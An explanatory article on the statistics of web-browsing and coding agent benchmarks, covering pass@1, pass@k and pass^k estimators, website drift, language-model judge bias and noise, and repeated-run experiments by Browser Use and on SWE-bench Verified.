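# Run-to-run variance in live web-browsing agent evaluations, and how pass@1 and pass@k scores can mislead

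## How a web agent is scored: runs, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating a web browser. Software called the scaffold shows the model the current page, supplies its instructions and tools, and turns its written replies into clicks and keystrokes. Developers compare web agents by giving each one the same list of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many it completes. A live-web benchmark uses real public websites, while a sandboxed benchmark uses copied or simulated sites that the evaluator can reset.

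The number of tasks an agent completes usually differs from run to run. With the same settings, an agent can complete a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon, so a published score of 60% is one sample from the range of scores it could have got. This variation matters a good deal when a new agent's claimed advantage is two or three percentage points.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

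*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early agent for live websites and a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 sites. In one task, the agent must look for the Smart Folio, an iPad cover, on Apple's website and find the closest pickup location to zip code 90038.

The scaffold opens a browser, takes a screenshot and draws a numbered border around most of the buttons, links and text boxes. The model receives this picture, text describing the numbered elements, and its earlier thoughts and actions. It writes a short thought and one action (click on this number, type that into the box), and the scaffold carries out the action and takes the next screenshot. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or has taken 15 steps. In the example from He and colleagues, the agent answers "Apple Tower Theatre", the name of an Apple store. A judge then marks the trajectory, the full record of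 what the agent saw, wrote and did, as a success or a failure. He and colleagues relied mainly on human judges, but they also tried a language model, GPT-4V, which agreed with the humans 85.3% of the time.

Repeating the task the next day can produce a different result, because the model's sampling, the page, the network and the judge can all vary between runs.

Sampling adds randomness at every step. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one. The temperature setting controls how often it departs from the most likely choice, and He and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves plenty of room for chance. Output still varies in practice at temperature 0, which in theory should make the model deterministic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, attribute the remaining randomness to floating-point rounding, parallel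 computation and the way servers batch requests. A small error can also persist because the model reads its own earlier output. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, describes an agent whose model sometimes added a stray formatting marker to its reply. The scaffold typed the marker into the website's search box, the site found nothing, and the marker, now part of the history, reappeared at every later step. This happened in 15 of 305 attempts, and 12 of the 13 that Han could score failed.

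The evaluator doesn't control the page. He et al. mention floating ads, pop-up windows and constant updates. In the Smart Folio task, the answer depends on what a store has in stock.

An agent can also fail a task because of an environment error, which is a failure outside its control, such as a page that does not load. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a proxy between agents and websites to inject ten-second delays, server errors and pages whose buttons did not work because their code had not loaded. The agents often did not recover, even when a person would have simply refreshed the page, and their success rates dropped significantly on three benchmarks. Some evaluators count a blocked page or an outage as a failed task, while others, as *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out, do not report such events at all.

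Only 22.3% of the WebVoyager tasks have a stable answer that an evaluator could list in advance. The rest are open-ended, have many acceptable answers or depend on real-time information, so a person or a model has to judge whether the agent succeeded. Language models are uneven judges. *WebForge* (2026) cites an evaluation called BrowserArena in which GPT-4o agreed with human judges only 68% of the time. Some judges also use the live web. The judge for the live-web benchmark in *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fetches the pages an agent cites, and those pages can change after the agent visits them and before the judge does.

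Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, also list ambiguous task wording and the evaluation software's rules on retries and timeouts as sources of variation. Their experiments counted any answer that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow connection could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Attempts, runs and drift

An attempt is one try by an agent at one task. A run is one attempt at every task in a benchmark, so a run of WebVoyager consists of 643 attempts. Run-to-run variance is the spread of scores when the same agent repeats the same benchmark under the same settings.

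Drift, unlike run-to-run variance, is a lasting change in websites or their content that alters what a task requires or whether anyone can do it. If Apple's store finder times out on Tuesday and works on Wednesday, that adds to run-to-run variance, but it is drift if Apple closes a store that the recorded answer depends on, because the answer is then wrong for every agent from that point on.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Averaging more runs shrinks the effect of run-to-run variance. It does nothing about drift, since ten runs in the same week all meet the same altered page. And drift is not slow. *WebForge* cites a finding by the developers of WebCanvas, another live-web benchmark, that 12% of the tasks they sampled from an older collection, Mind2Web, had expired within one year. On 100 public tasks from a benchmark released in 2026, Han found 13 in the same year whose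 reference answers no longer matched the live site or rested on a different definition of the quantity in question. (Another 16 sites were unreachable from Han's network, which is neither drift nor chance. It is a fact about where the evaluator sat.)

*TimeWarp* (2026) describes such changes as a persistent limit on reproducing live-web results, and predicts that anti-bot measures will make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues try to contain it by evaluating agents on each task within about a week of writing it, and they recommend publishing the evaluation date with the score. Whether a change counts as variance or drift depends on the timescale. If a site tests a redesign for one week, the change is variance over a year of runs but drift in a comparison of Monday's run with Friday's.

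### Three measures and how to estimate them

Suppose that an agent has some fixed probability p of succeeding at a particular task, and that its attempts are independent of one another. Three measures follow, each averaged over all the tasks in the benchmark:

- pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, p.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k.
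- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed, p^k.

Pass@k and pass^k are equal at k = 1 and diverge quickly as k grows. For a task with a per-run success probability of p = 0.6, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is 8%.

Nobody knows p, of course. What an evaluator has is m attempts at the task, of which c succeeded. The standard estimates for that task use C(a, b), the number of ways to choose b things from a:

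pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The estimates of pass@k and pass^k come from counting subsets of k attempts. If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts and k = 2, there are ten different pairs of attempts. In one pair both attempts fail, so the other nine contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. In three pairs both attempts succeed, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3.

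Plugging the observed success rate, 3/5, into the definitions makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high. It gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2. Both differ from the counted values because this method amounts to drawing attempts with replacement. Of the 25 ordered draws of two attempts out of five, five pick the same attempt twice. Those five can only be double successes or double failures, so they inflate the share of both.

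Somebody might object that if p really is 0.6, then 0.84 and 0.36 are exactly right and the counted values are wrong. For this one outcome, yes. But an agent with p = 0.6 does not get three out of five every time, and an unbiased estimate has to be right on average over everything that could have happened:

| Successes out of 5 | Chance of this if p = 0.6 | pass@2, counted | pass@2, plug-in | pass^2, counted | pass^2, plug-in |
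|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.840 | 0.792 | 0.360 | 0.408 |

On average, the counted estimates equal the true values, while the plug-in estimates are off by p(1 − p)/m, which here makes pass@k 0.048 too low and pass^k 0.048 too high. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) proved in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the counted estimate of pass@k is unbiased. They also showed that the plug-in estimate is still too low even when the number of attempts exceeds five times k. Because more attempts reduce this shortfall, an evaluator who uses the plug-in estimate can seem to improve an agent merely by running it more often.

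### Where the measures came from

"At least one of k" began as a measure for programs that write code. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description in English, into C++. Their system could try up to B candidate programs, compiling each one and running it on public tests. It stopped at the first program that passed, which counted as correct only if it also passed hidden tests. Their measure, "success rate at B", was 44.7% with up to 100 tries, compared with about a quarter for the single likeliest translation.

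Chen and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's Codex model, credit Kulal and colleagues with pass@k and supplied the counted estimate above. (Kulal and colleagues' version was slightly stricter, because the search ended in failure as soon as a program passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones.) Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems, each with unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program returns the right output. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of them with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample was correct for 77.5% of the problems.

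Counting any success out of 100 was reasonable here because a programmer with a good set of tests can run all 100 programs and keep one that passes. The failures use only a little computing time. Chen and colleagues stated that pass@k assumes an oracle, a selector that already knows the unit tests. When they instead picked the sample with the highest model confidence, they solved 44.5% of the problems. So most of the gain from 37.7% to 77.5% depended on having the tests.

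The user of a web agent usually can't tell which of several attempts succeeded. For example, five attempts at the Smart Folio task might name two different stores, and the user wouldn't know which was right. If the task is to place an order, the failed attempts may have placed orders too.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents. The agents talk to a simulated customer and change records in a shop's or an airline's database, without using a browser. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. They argued that pass@k suits finding solutions, whereas a company that handles the same request thousands of times needs reliability, which pass^k measures. The best agent they tested, built on GPT-4o, had an average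 success rate of 61.2% on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Those two figures also show the error in a second shortcut, which uses the benchmark average instead of each task's success rate. Raising 0.612 to the eighth power gives 2%, far below what Yao and colleagues measured. The calculation would be right only if every task were equally hard for the agent, but the agent completes some tasks nearly every time, and those raise pass^8. Unlike the first shortcut, this one makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high. On a benchmark where half the tasks always succeed and half always fail, pass@2 is 50%, but the shortcut gives 75%. Calculating pass@k or pass^k therefore requires results for each task, not just a headline score.

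Sampling settings also affect these scores. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A developer can therefore raise an agent's pass@k by making it more erratic, but this lowers its pass@1.

### What "pass@1" leaves out

For k = 1, both estimates reduce to c/m, the share of attempts that succeeded. Averaged over tasks, this is the mean score of the m runs, or the score of a single run when m = 1. Both are called pass@1. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most papers on agents report pass@1 from one run of each task, and that papers rarely state the number of runs. *SEATauBench* (2026) instead defines pass@1 as the mean success rate over independent trials. In code generation, *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that StarCoder's developers drew 200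 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through an online interface. All of these methods estimate the probability that one attempt succeeds, but their precision varies widely with the number of attempts.

How imprecise is a single run? Number the tasks from 1 to N and let pᵢ be the agent's chance of success on task i. One attempt scores 1 or 0, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The score of a run is the average of N such results, so if the attempts are independent, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, sets out,

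variance of a single run's score = (1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest, at 0.25, when the agent is as likely to fail a task as to pass it. It is zero when the agent always passes or always fails the task, so all the variance comes from tasks with pᵢ between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent averages 50% on each of three 100-task benchmarks. If every task in the first is a coin flip, the standard deviation of a run's score (the square root of the variance) is 5 percentage points. If the agent always passes 40 tasks in the second, always fails 40 and has a 50% chance on the other 20, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. If it always passes 50 tasks in the third and always fails the other 50, every run scores exactly 50%. Averaging m runs divides the variance by m, so averaging five runs on the first benchmark would reduce the standard deviation from 5 points to 2.2.

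One run cannot show which of these cases applies, because a task the agent passes half the time can produce the same result as one it always passes. It does give a rough upper limit on the variance, since for a given average the variance is greatest when all tasks are equally hard. Han's agent scored 57 out of 100 in its final official run at a competition whose organizers returned only the total, so the standard deviation from independent chance is at most about 5 points. With at least two attempts per task, an evaluator can estimate the variance much better by estimating each pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) separately. Using the spread of total scores across several runs is much less precise. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times larger.

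The formula covers a fixed list of tasks. Whether the agent would do as well on other tasks of the same kind is a separate question, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles it by treating the list as a sample from a larger population. That adds a second source of variance, the luck of which tasks made the list, and repeating the same tasks does not reduce it. Mixing up the two is easy. One formula that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for error bars pools every attempt as if each were a fresh, independent task, which Miller warns against. Applied to five runs of the benchmark with 50 certain passes and 50 certain failures, it gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The true figure is 0 for the same list and about 5 for a new one. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Mustahsan and colleagues separate the two sources correctly.)

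Independence is the assumption that live websites are most likely to violate. An outage or a block can make every task on one site fail at once, which makes the real spread between runs wider than the formula predicts. A time limit on the whole run also links tasks, because slow pages early on leave less time for later, unrelated tasks. In Han's first official run, which scored 31, the agent had finished only 79 of the 100 tasks when the time limit expired.

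## One agent run five times on 106 live tasks and graded by eleven judges

An evaluator needs at least two attempts per task to find out which tasks are unstable. Browser Use, a company that sells browser agents, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 five times on the same 106 live-web tasks, with one scaffold and one configuration. *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, a post by Gregor Zunic, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, describes the runs. The post is undated, but the models in it date from 2026. The data are the company's own, on its own tasks, which calls for some caution, though a seller of agents has little to gain from showing that they are erratic.

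Each run completed about 89 of the 106 tasks, but a different set each time. Over the five runs, 64 tasks succeeded every time, 2 never succeeded, and 40 succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Zunic attributes the mixed results to small mistakes, such as misreading a filter, clicking the wrong thing, or giving up one step early.

### Three scores from the same 530 attempts

With exactly five attempts per task, the estimators from the previous section reduce to counting the tasks on which the agent succeeded at least once (pass@5) or all five times (pass^5).

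| Measure | Tasks out of 106 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, averaged over five runs | about 89 | 84% |
| pass@5 | 104 | 98% |
| pass^5 | 64 | 60% |

(Zunic gives the single-run score as 85%, which would be 90 tasks.)

So a developer could truthfully report 98%, 84% or 60% for this agent. The 38-point gap between the highest and lowest scores comes from the 40 unstable tasks. Estimating pass^5 by raising the average to the fifth power would have given 42%, because that shortcut ignores differences between tasks.

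Zunic writes that the 64 tasks "work every time", which is a bit too strong. A task with a 90% chance of success on each run has a 59% chance of passing all five, so some of the 64 probably belong with the 40 and passed all five by luck.

### How far apart two runs can land

At about 89 successes per run, the five runs total about 445. The 64 tasks that succeeded every time account for 320 of those, which leaves about 125 successes in 200 attempts at the 40 unstable tasks, or 62.5%. If each of the 40 has exactly that chance of success, the other 66 always give the same result, and all attempts are independent, the variance of a run's total is 40 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 9.4. The standard deviation is then 3.1 tasks, or 2.9 percentage points.

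The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times that of a single run, or about 4.1 points, so two runs of the same agent can differ by about 8 points at the 95% level. GPT-5.5 could score 80% on one day and 88% on the next without any improvement to the agent.

Two of the assumptions are certainly false, and correcting them would change the variance in opposite directions. The 40 tasks will not all have the same success rate, and unequal rates lower the variance. If 25 of the tasks succeeded 85% of the time and 15 succeeded 25% of the time, the average would still be 62.5%, but the standard deviation would fall to 2.3 points. If the agent was merely lucky on any of the 64 tasks, those tasks add variance that the calculation leaves out.

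We can check the estimate without either assumption by counting the tasks on which two runs disagree. For a task with success probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the task's variance, so half the average number of disagreements estimates the variance of a run's total. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, four disagree on a task with one or four successes out of five, and six disagree on a task with two or three. Since the 40 tasks share 125 successes, the average pair of runs must have disagreed on between 16 and 23 tasks. That puts the standard deviation between 2.7 and 3.2 points and the 95% limit for two runs between about 7 and 9, which is consistent with the rough figure of 8. However, outages and blocks that hit a whole site at once could widen the spread between runs on different days.

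Two runs with the same total of 89 differ on about 20 tasks, with each run ahead on about ten. Zunic recommends comparing models task by task, and reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 on fourteen specific tasks, which a developer can usefully read. But a second run of GPT-5.5 would also have been ahead of the first on 8 to 12 tasks, even though the model is the same. Zunic adds that pairing removes most of the noise because both models face the same task. Pairing does remove the effect of one model drawing easier tasks than the other, but the 8-point figure already assumes identical tasks, and pairing does not reduce either agent's own randomness.

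Zunic also writes that Luna, an OpenAI model, solved two fewer tasks than Opus 5 at a sixteenth of the cost. The cost difference is real, but a gap of two tasks is smaller than the typical gap between two runs of GPT-5.5, so if each figure comes from one run, either model might be better.

These numbers also reflect how the attempts were graded. People labelled only about a fifth of the 530 attempts, and an automatic judge presumably graded the rest. Whenever it graded equivalent attempts at the same task differently, the agent's performance on that task looked unstable even if it was steady.

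### The same attempts under eleven judges

In Zunic's second experiment, eleven language models graded the same 104 finished attempts, each at a different task. They all agreed that 48 attempts passed and 9 failed, but disagreed on the other 47 (45%). The strictest judge passed 65 attempts (62.5%) and the most lenient passed 87 (83.7%).

In one of the contested attempts, the agent had to open a recommended "space" on a website, check a top contributor's profile and return the number of followers. The page of recommended spaces required a login, so the agent used a public space instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed the attempt and six failed it based on the same screenshots. They agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether a substitute space counts, because the task's wording is unclear on this.

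Zunic files all this under "judge noise", defined as one finished attempt getting different verdicts when graded twice. But swapping the model is a different test from asking the same model again, and most of the 21-point spread looks like bias: some judges are simply stricter than others. If all eleven had been equally strict and had flipped a coin for each of the 47 contested attempts, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would have been about 10 points on average. The actual gap was twice that. (Eleven repeat runs of the agent itself would span about 9 points.)

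Averaging reduces noise but not bias. Bias doesn't distort a comparison if one judge grades both agents and is equally lenient to both. But if a developer grades a new agent with one judge and copies the rival's score from a paper that used another, the difference between judges alone could create a 21-point lead on these figures.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Zunic attributes part of the instability to asking judges for a pass or fail verdict. Suppose a judge would rate an attempt 51 out of 100 the first time and 49 the second. If the pass mark is 50, that two-point difference turns a pass into a failure and lowers the score on a 106-task benchmark by almost a full percentage point. Averaging the ratings would lower it by 0.02 points.

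The company tested this by running one judge four times on the same trajectories, changing only a setting that should not have affected the answer. The benchmark score swung by 20 points when results were counted as passes and failures, while the average of the 0 to 100 scores moved by half a point. If a fifth of the tasks crossed the cutoff for passing but the average barely moved, either those tasks all scored within a few points of the cutoff or other scores moved the opposite way. In the first case, a better-placed cutoff would have removed much of the swing.

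Browser Use had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. Yue (2026) wrote in *Browser Agent Benchmark* that the company used true-or-false verdicts because language models scoring against a rubric give middling marks to successes and failures alike. Both observations can be correct. A judge that gave every attempt 60 would be perfectly stable but would not distinguish success from failure, and a benchmark average that moves by only half a point does not rule out a milder form of this problem.

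An average score also measures something different from a success rate. Sixty out of 100 could mean that the agent finished 60% of its tasks, or that it got slightly more than halfway through all of them, and a partly completed flight booking is of little use to a customer. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps, reports both measures. GPT-5.4 came slightly closer to the correct final state than Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus on a partial-credit measure (0.865 against 0.848), but it fully succeeded on only 41.5% of tasks, against 48.8% for Opus. About half of the attempts with a partial score of at least 0.8 failed under the stricter rule. For the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0, the research group Epoch AI plots the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint and includes the partial score in its data. Publishing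 both seems right, since pass@k and pass^k require each attempt to be marked as a success or a failure.

Using scores instead of verdicts raises the question of how to treat large gaps. In Zunic's data, Opus beat xAI's Grok on 44 tasks by an average of 12.3 points, and Grok beat Opus on 28 tasks by an average of 26.7. Grok's average score is therefore about 2 points higher, though Opus won more tasks. Zunic sides with Opus, arguing that a 90-point gap on one task nearly always comes from odd judging. That may be right, but we should also expect such a gap when one agent completes a task and the other doesn't. Even a single model completed 40 of the 106 tasks in some runs but not in others.

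### A median of three judges

The other remedy is to have three judges score each attempt and take the median. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the median has about two-thirds of the standard deviation of a single judge's score. The average does slightly better, at 58%, but a single outlier can change it a lot. With scores of 96, 98 and 10, the average is 68 and the median is 96. Zunic reports that the company's whole-run score now moves by about a point when it repeats the grading.

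The 10 may have been right, though. Zunic describes a task to extract listings under $2,000 in which the agent set the filter to $20,000 at step 34 of a 160-step trajectory. The later steps looked orderly, but their results were wrong. Judges have to search the trajectory to find such an error, and some will miss it. Suppose each judge independently has a 30% chance of spotting it. The median of three judges reflects the error only if at least two of them spot it, which happens 22% of the time. Taking the median therefore helps with errors that most judges notice, but it makes grading more lenient, and also more consistent, when errors are well hidden.

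Browser Use tried having a fourth model decide when scores were widely split. The fourth model's decisions were inconsistent and the final number varied more than before, so the company went back to the median and accepted that it would miss some real failures. Zunic acknowledges that the procedure makes the judge "consistent, not correct".

Zunic does not report how often any of the eleven judges, or the median of three, matched the company's human labels, which covered all 104 attempts. The true success rate could lie anywhere in the 21-point range, or outside it.

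### What agreement with humans measures

Other evaluators have published that comparison. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and a judge called WebJudge. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, keeps those rated 3 or higher, and then decides whether the attempt succeeded. At least two people labelled every attempt by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. WebJudge agreed with the human verdict 83.6% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 85.7% on o4-mini.

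An agreement of 85% sounds like an error of a few points in the final score, and sometimes it is. These are the success rates for four of the agents:

| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

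Human judges put Operator 5 points ahead of Claude, while the two versions of WebJudge put the lead at 12 and 11 points. Each version graded both agents, but its bias did not cancel out because it graded one agent more harshly than the other.

WebJudge was also very consistent. Xue and colleagues ran the GPT-4o version three times over the same attempts, and the success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points, with a maximum of 1.8. But it overestimated success rates by an average of 7.8 points, which a check of its consistency alone would not have revealed.

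Even a grading standard deviation of 1.1 points can obscure a published result. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a WebJudge-style evaluator to compare scaffolds on web tasks, and its own scaffold beat the best alternative by 1.3 points with one model and 0.6 with another. If that evaluator was about as noisy as the original, the difference between two sets of attempts, each graded once, would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, before counting any randomness from the agents.

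*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes NavEval, a judge that reads the browser's network requests as well as the final screenshot. Such evidence would reveal a $20,000 filter. On the paper's own benchmark, NavEval agreed with human reviewers 91.2% of the time, compared with between 71% and 81% for WebJudge, depending on the model behind it. On Online-Mind2Web, NavEval's agreement rate reached 97%. Agreement rates depend on both the judge and the set of attempts, so a developer cannot assume that WebJudge's 85% will hold on a new benchmark.

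A judge can also agree with human graders often simply because most attempts fail. Human graders passed about a quarter of the attempts in *WebRetriever*'s two navigation tests, so a judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with them about 75% of the time. The o4-mini version of WebJudge agreed 75.1% of the time. Despite its accuracy, NavEval gave every agent a higher success rate than the human graders did in both tests, by averages of 2.5 and 3.1 points.

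For pass@k, the false positive rate, which is the share of failed attempts that a judge passes, matters most. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a rate of 22% or more for WebJudge and 45% or more for the original WebVoyager judge. The paper's new judge, the Universal Verifier, had a rate close to zero and agreed with humans as often as humans agreed with each other. Giving the older judges a newer model helped only modestly.

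If an agent cannot do a task at all and its judge wrongly passes 22% of failures, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 71% when the judge's errors are independent (it stays at 22% if the judge always makes the same mistake). Independent false failures lower pass^k. If a judge wrongly fails one success in ten, an agent that always succeeds would get five straight passes on only 59% of tasks. These errors therefore raise pass@k, lower pass^k, and make an agent look more erratic than it is. If the automatic judge in Browser Use's five-run experiment made independent errors of this kind, the true pass@5 is somewhat below 98%, the true pass^5 is somewhat above 60%, and fewer than 40 tasks were really unstable.

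Repeating the grading does not solve this. Yue's *How we built scalable evaluation infrastructure for AI web agents* argues that the company's judge, which agreed with human labels 87% of the time, was "unbiased when wrong", so many runs and judgments would offset its errors. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 13% of failures and wrongly fails 13% of successes. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will score 50% on average, but an agent with a true rate of 80% will score 72%, however many times the test is repeated, because more of its successes are marked as failures than the reverse. Such a judge shrinks the differences between agents' scores by about a quarter.

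Programs that check an agent's work, the usual alternative to a language-model judge, have biases of their own. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which language models write the checks for agent tasks, found that the generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct work, while the benchmarks' official checks tended to accept incorrect work.

### Judge noise and agent noise, measured apart

Browser Use's two experiments do not separate the agent's randomness from the judge's, since the five-run counts contain both. Ma and colleagues separated them for two models on the 258 tasks of MM-ToolSandBox. They ran the judge three times on the same finished attempts, and then ran the whole process three times from scratch:

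| Model | Re-grading the same attempts | Repeating everything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 points | 1.21 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.79 points | 0.70 points |

The entries are standard deviations of the success rate. Taken at face value, the judge alone contributes about as much noise as the agent and the judge together, which for Kimi is impossible, since a full repeat includes a fresh grading. This happens because three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it, so Kimi's 0.70 is compatible with anything from 0.4 to 4.4 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that both sources are small. The table supports the view that neither is enormous, but it can't show which is larger.

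These figures are well below the 2.9 points from Browser Use. Some of the difference is due to benchmark size. With the same instability per task, a benchmark of 258 tasks would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The rest may come from the simulated apps, which do not time out or block agents, or from the small number of runs.

Bias was the larger problem here too. Three experts labelled 100 attempts, and pairs of them agreed 89% of the time on average, which is a realistic ceiling for a judge. The main judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the majority label 86% of the time. It wrongly passed only 2 of 56 failures but wrongly failed 12 of 44 successes, so it put the success rate at 34%, compared with 44% from the human labels. This 10-point error was much larger than the judge's re-grading noise, which was under 1 point. Ma and colleagues chose this judge because they preferred one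 that understates success, and they tell readers to treat its scores as a lower bound.

They also graded every agent with two other judges. The overall ranking hardly changed, so comparisons between weak and strong agents were fairly safe, but close comparisons were less reliable. Under the Claude judge, Qwen 3.5-27B scored 34.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 41.5%. Under a judge from the Qwen family, they scored 47.3% and 47.2%. Compared with a judge built on Google's Gemini, the Qwen judge raised Qwen agents' scores by an average of 6.8 points and other agents' scores by 1.3.

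That finding bears on Browser Use's current leaderboard, *Best model for browser agents* (2026), which scores agents from 0 to 100 on 180 live tasks. It uses one named judge for every model, as Zunic recommends. The judge is an OpenAI model, and so are the four highest-ranked models. They may well deserve their places, and Ma and colleagues found no such favouritism in their Claude judge, but adding a second judge from another model family would be an easy check.

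### Best of five

Zunic's advice for handling the agent's own randomness is to "run more than once and show best-of-N". Running more than once is clearly right, and the company's figures can be used to test whether showing best-of-N is too.

If best-of-N means counting a task as done when any attempt succeeds, GPT-5.5's best-of-five score is 98%. An agent that completed the same 104 tasks in all five runs would also score 98%, even though it would fail only about one attempt in fifty, while GPT-5.5 fails about one in six. Reporting best-of-five therefore hides the noise between runs.

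Pass@5 also shrinks the differences between agents. A hypothetical weaker agent might match GPT-5.5 on the 64 steady tasks but succeed only 40% of the time on the 40 unstable ones, compared with GPT-5.5's 62.5%. Its pass@1 would be 75%, more than 8 points below GPT-5.5's, but its expected pass@5 would be 95%, less than 3 points below. Yue observes in *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* that task sets that separated models a year ago now return pass rates above 90%, which makes this an awkward time to adopt a measure that shrinks differences further.

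The phrase could also mean reporting the best whole run out of N. With a standard deviation of 2.9 points, the best of five runs would on average score about 87%, about 3 points above the agent's true average, and the best of ten would score higher still. A developer who compared the best of ten runs of a new agent with a single run of the old one would probably see an improvement even if the new agent were no better.

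Neither version matches what a customer gets, which is one attempt with an 84% chance of success and no panel of judges to choose the best run. Browser Use handled this better in its earlier posts. Yue called the lack of error bars in agent benchmarks "alarming", and the company's January 2026 benchmark averaged several runs per model and showed the standard error. The October leaderboard has no error bars and doesn't give the number of runs.

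## Sixty thousand coding-agent attempts: randomness without the web

Browser Use's 40 tasks may have been unstable because of the agent, the websites or the judge. In coding benchmarks, the agent works on a stored copy of a program and is graded by automatic tests, with no live websites or language-model judge. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts on one such benchmark, and the scores still varied by several points from run to run.

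The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems that people reported in open-source software. The agent reads the report, explores the code and edits it, and passes if the edited code passes a set of unit tests. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds. The researchers wrote the first, nano-agent, themselves, so no model could have seen it in training. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in the second, R2E-Gym.

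Every combination ran at the temperature its developers recommend or use (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and again at temperature 0. That makes twelve configurations, with ten runs of 500 tasks each. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation over the ten runs, in percentage points:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
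|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs ranged from 2.2 points (Qwen3-32B on nano-agent at its usual temperature) to 6.0 points (Devstral-2 at temperature 0). This gap tends to grow with the number of runs. It averages about 2.3 standard deviations for five runs and about three for ten, so the standard deviation is better for comparing experiments. The median standard deviation here was 1.5 points.

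With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that many papers claim improvements of this size from single runs. They calculate that detecting a real 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent. Large differences take fewer runs to detect. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, so one run with each would have been enough to show that the scaffold mattered.

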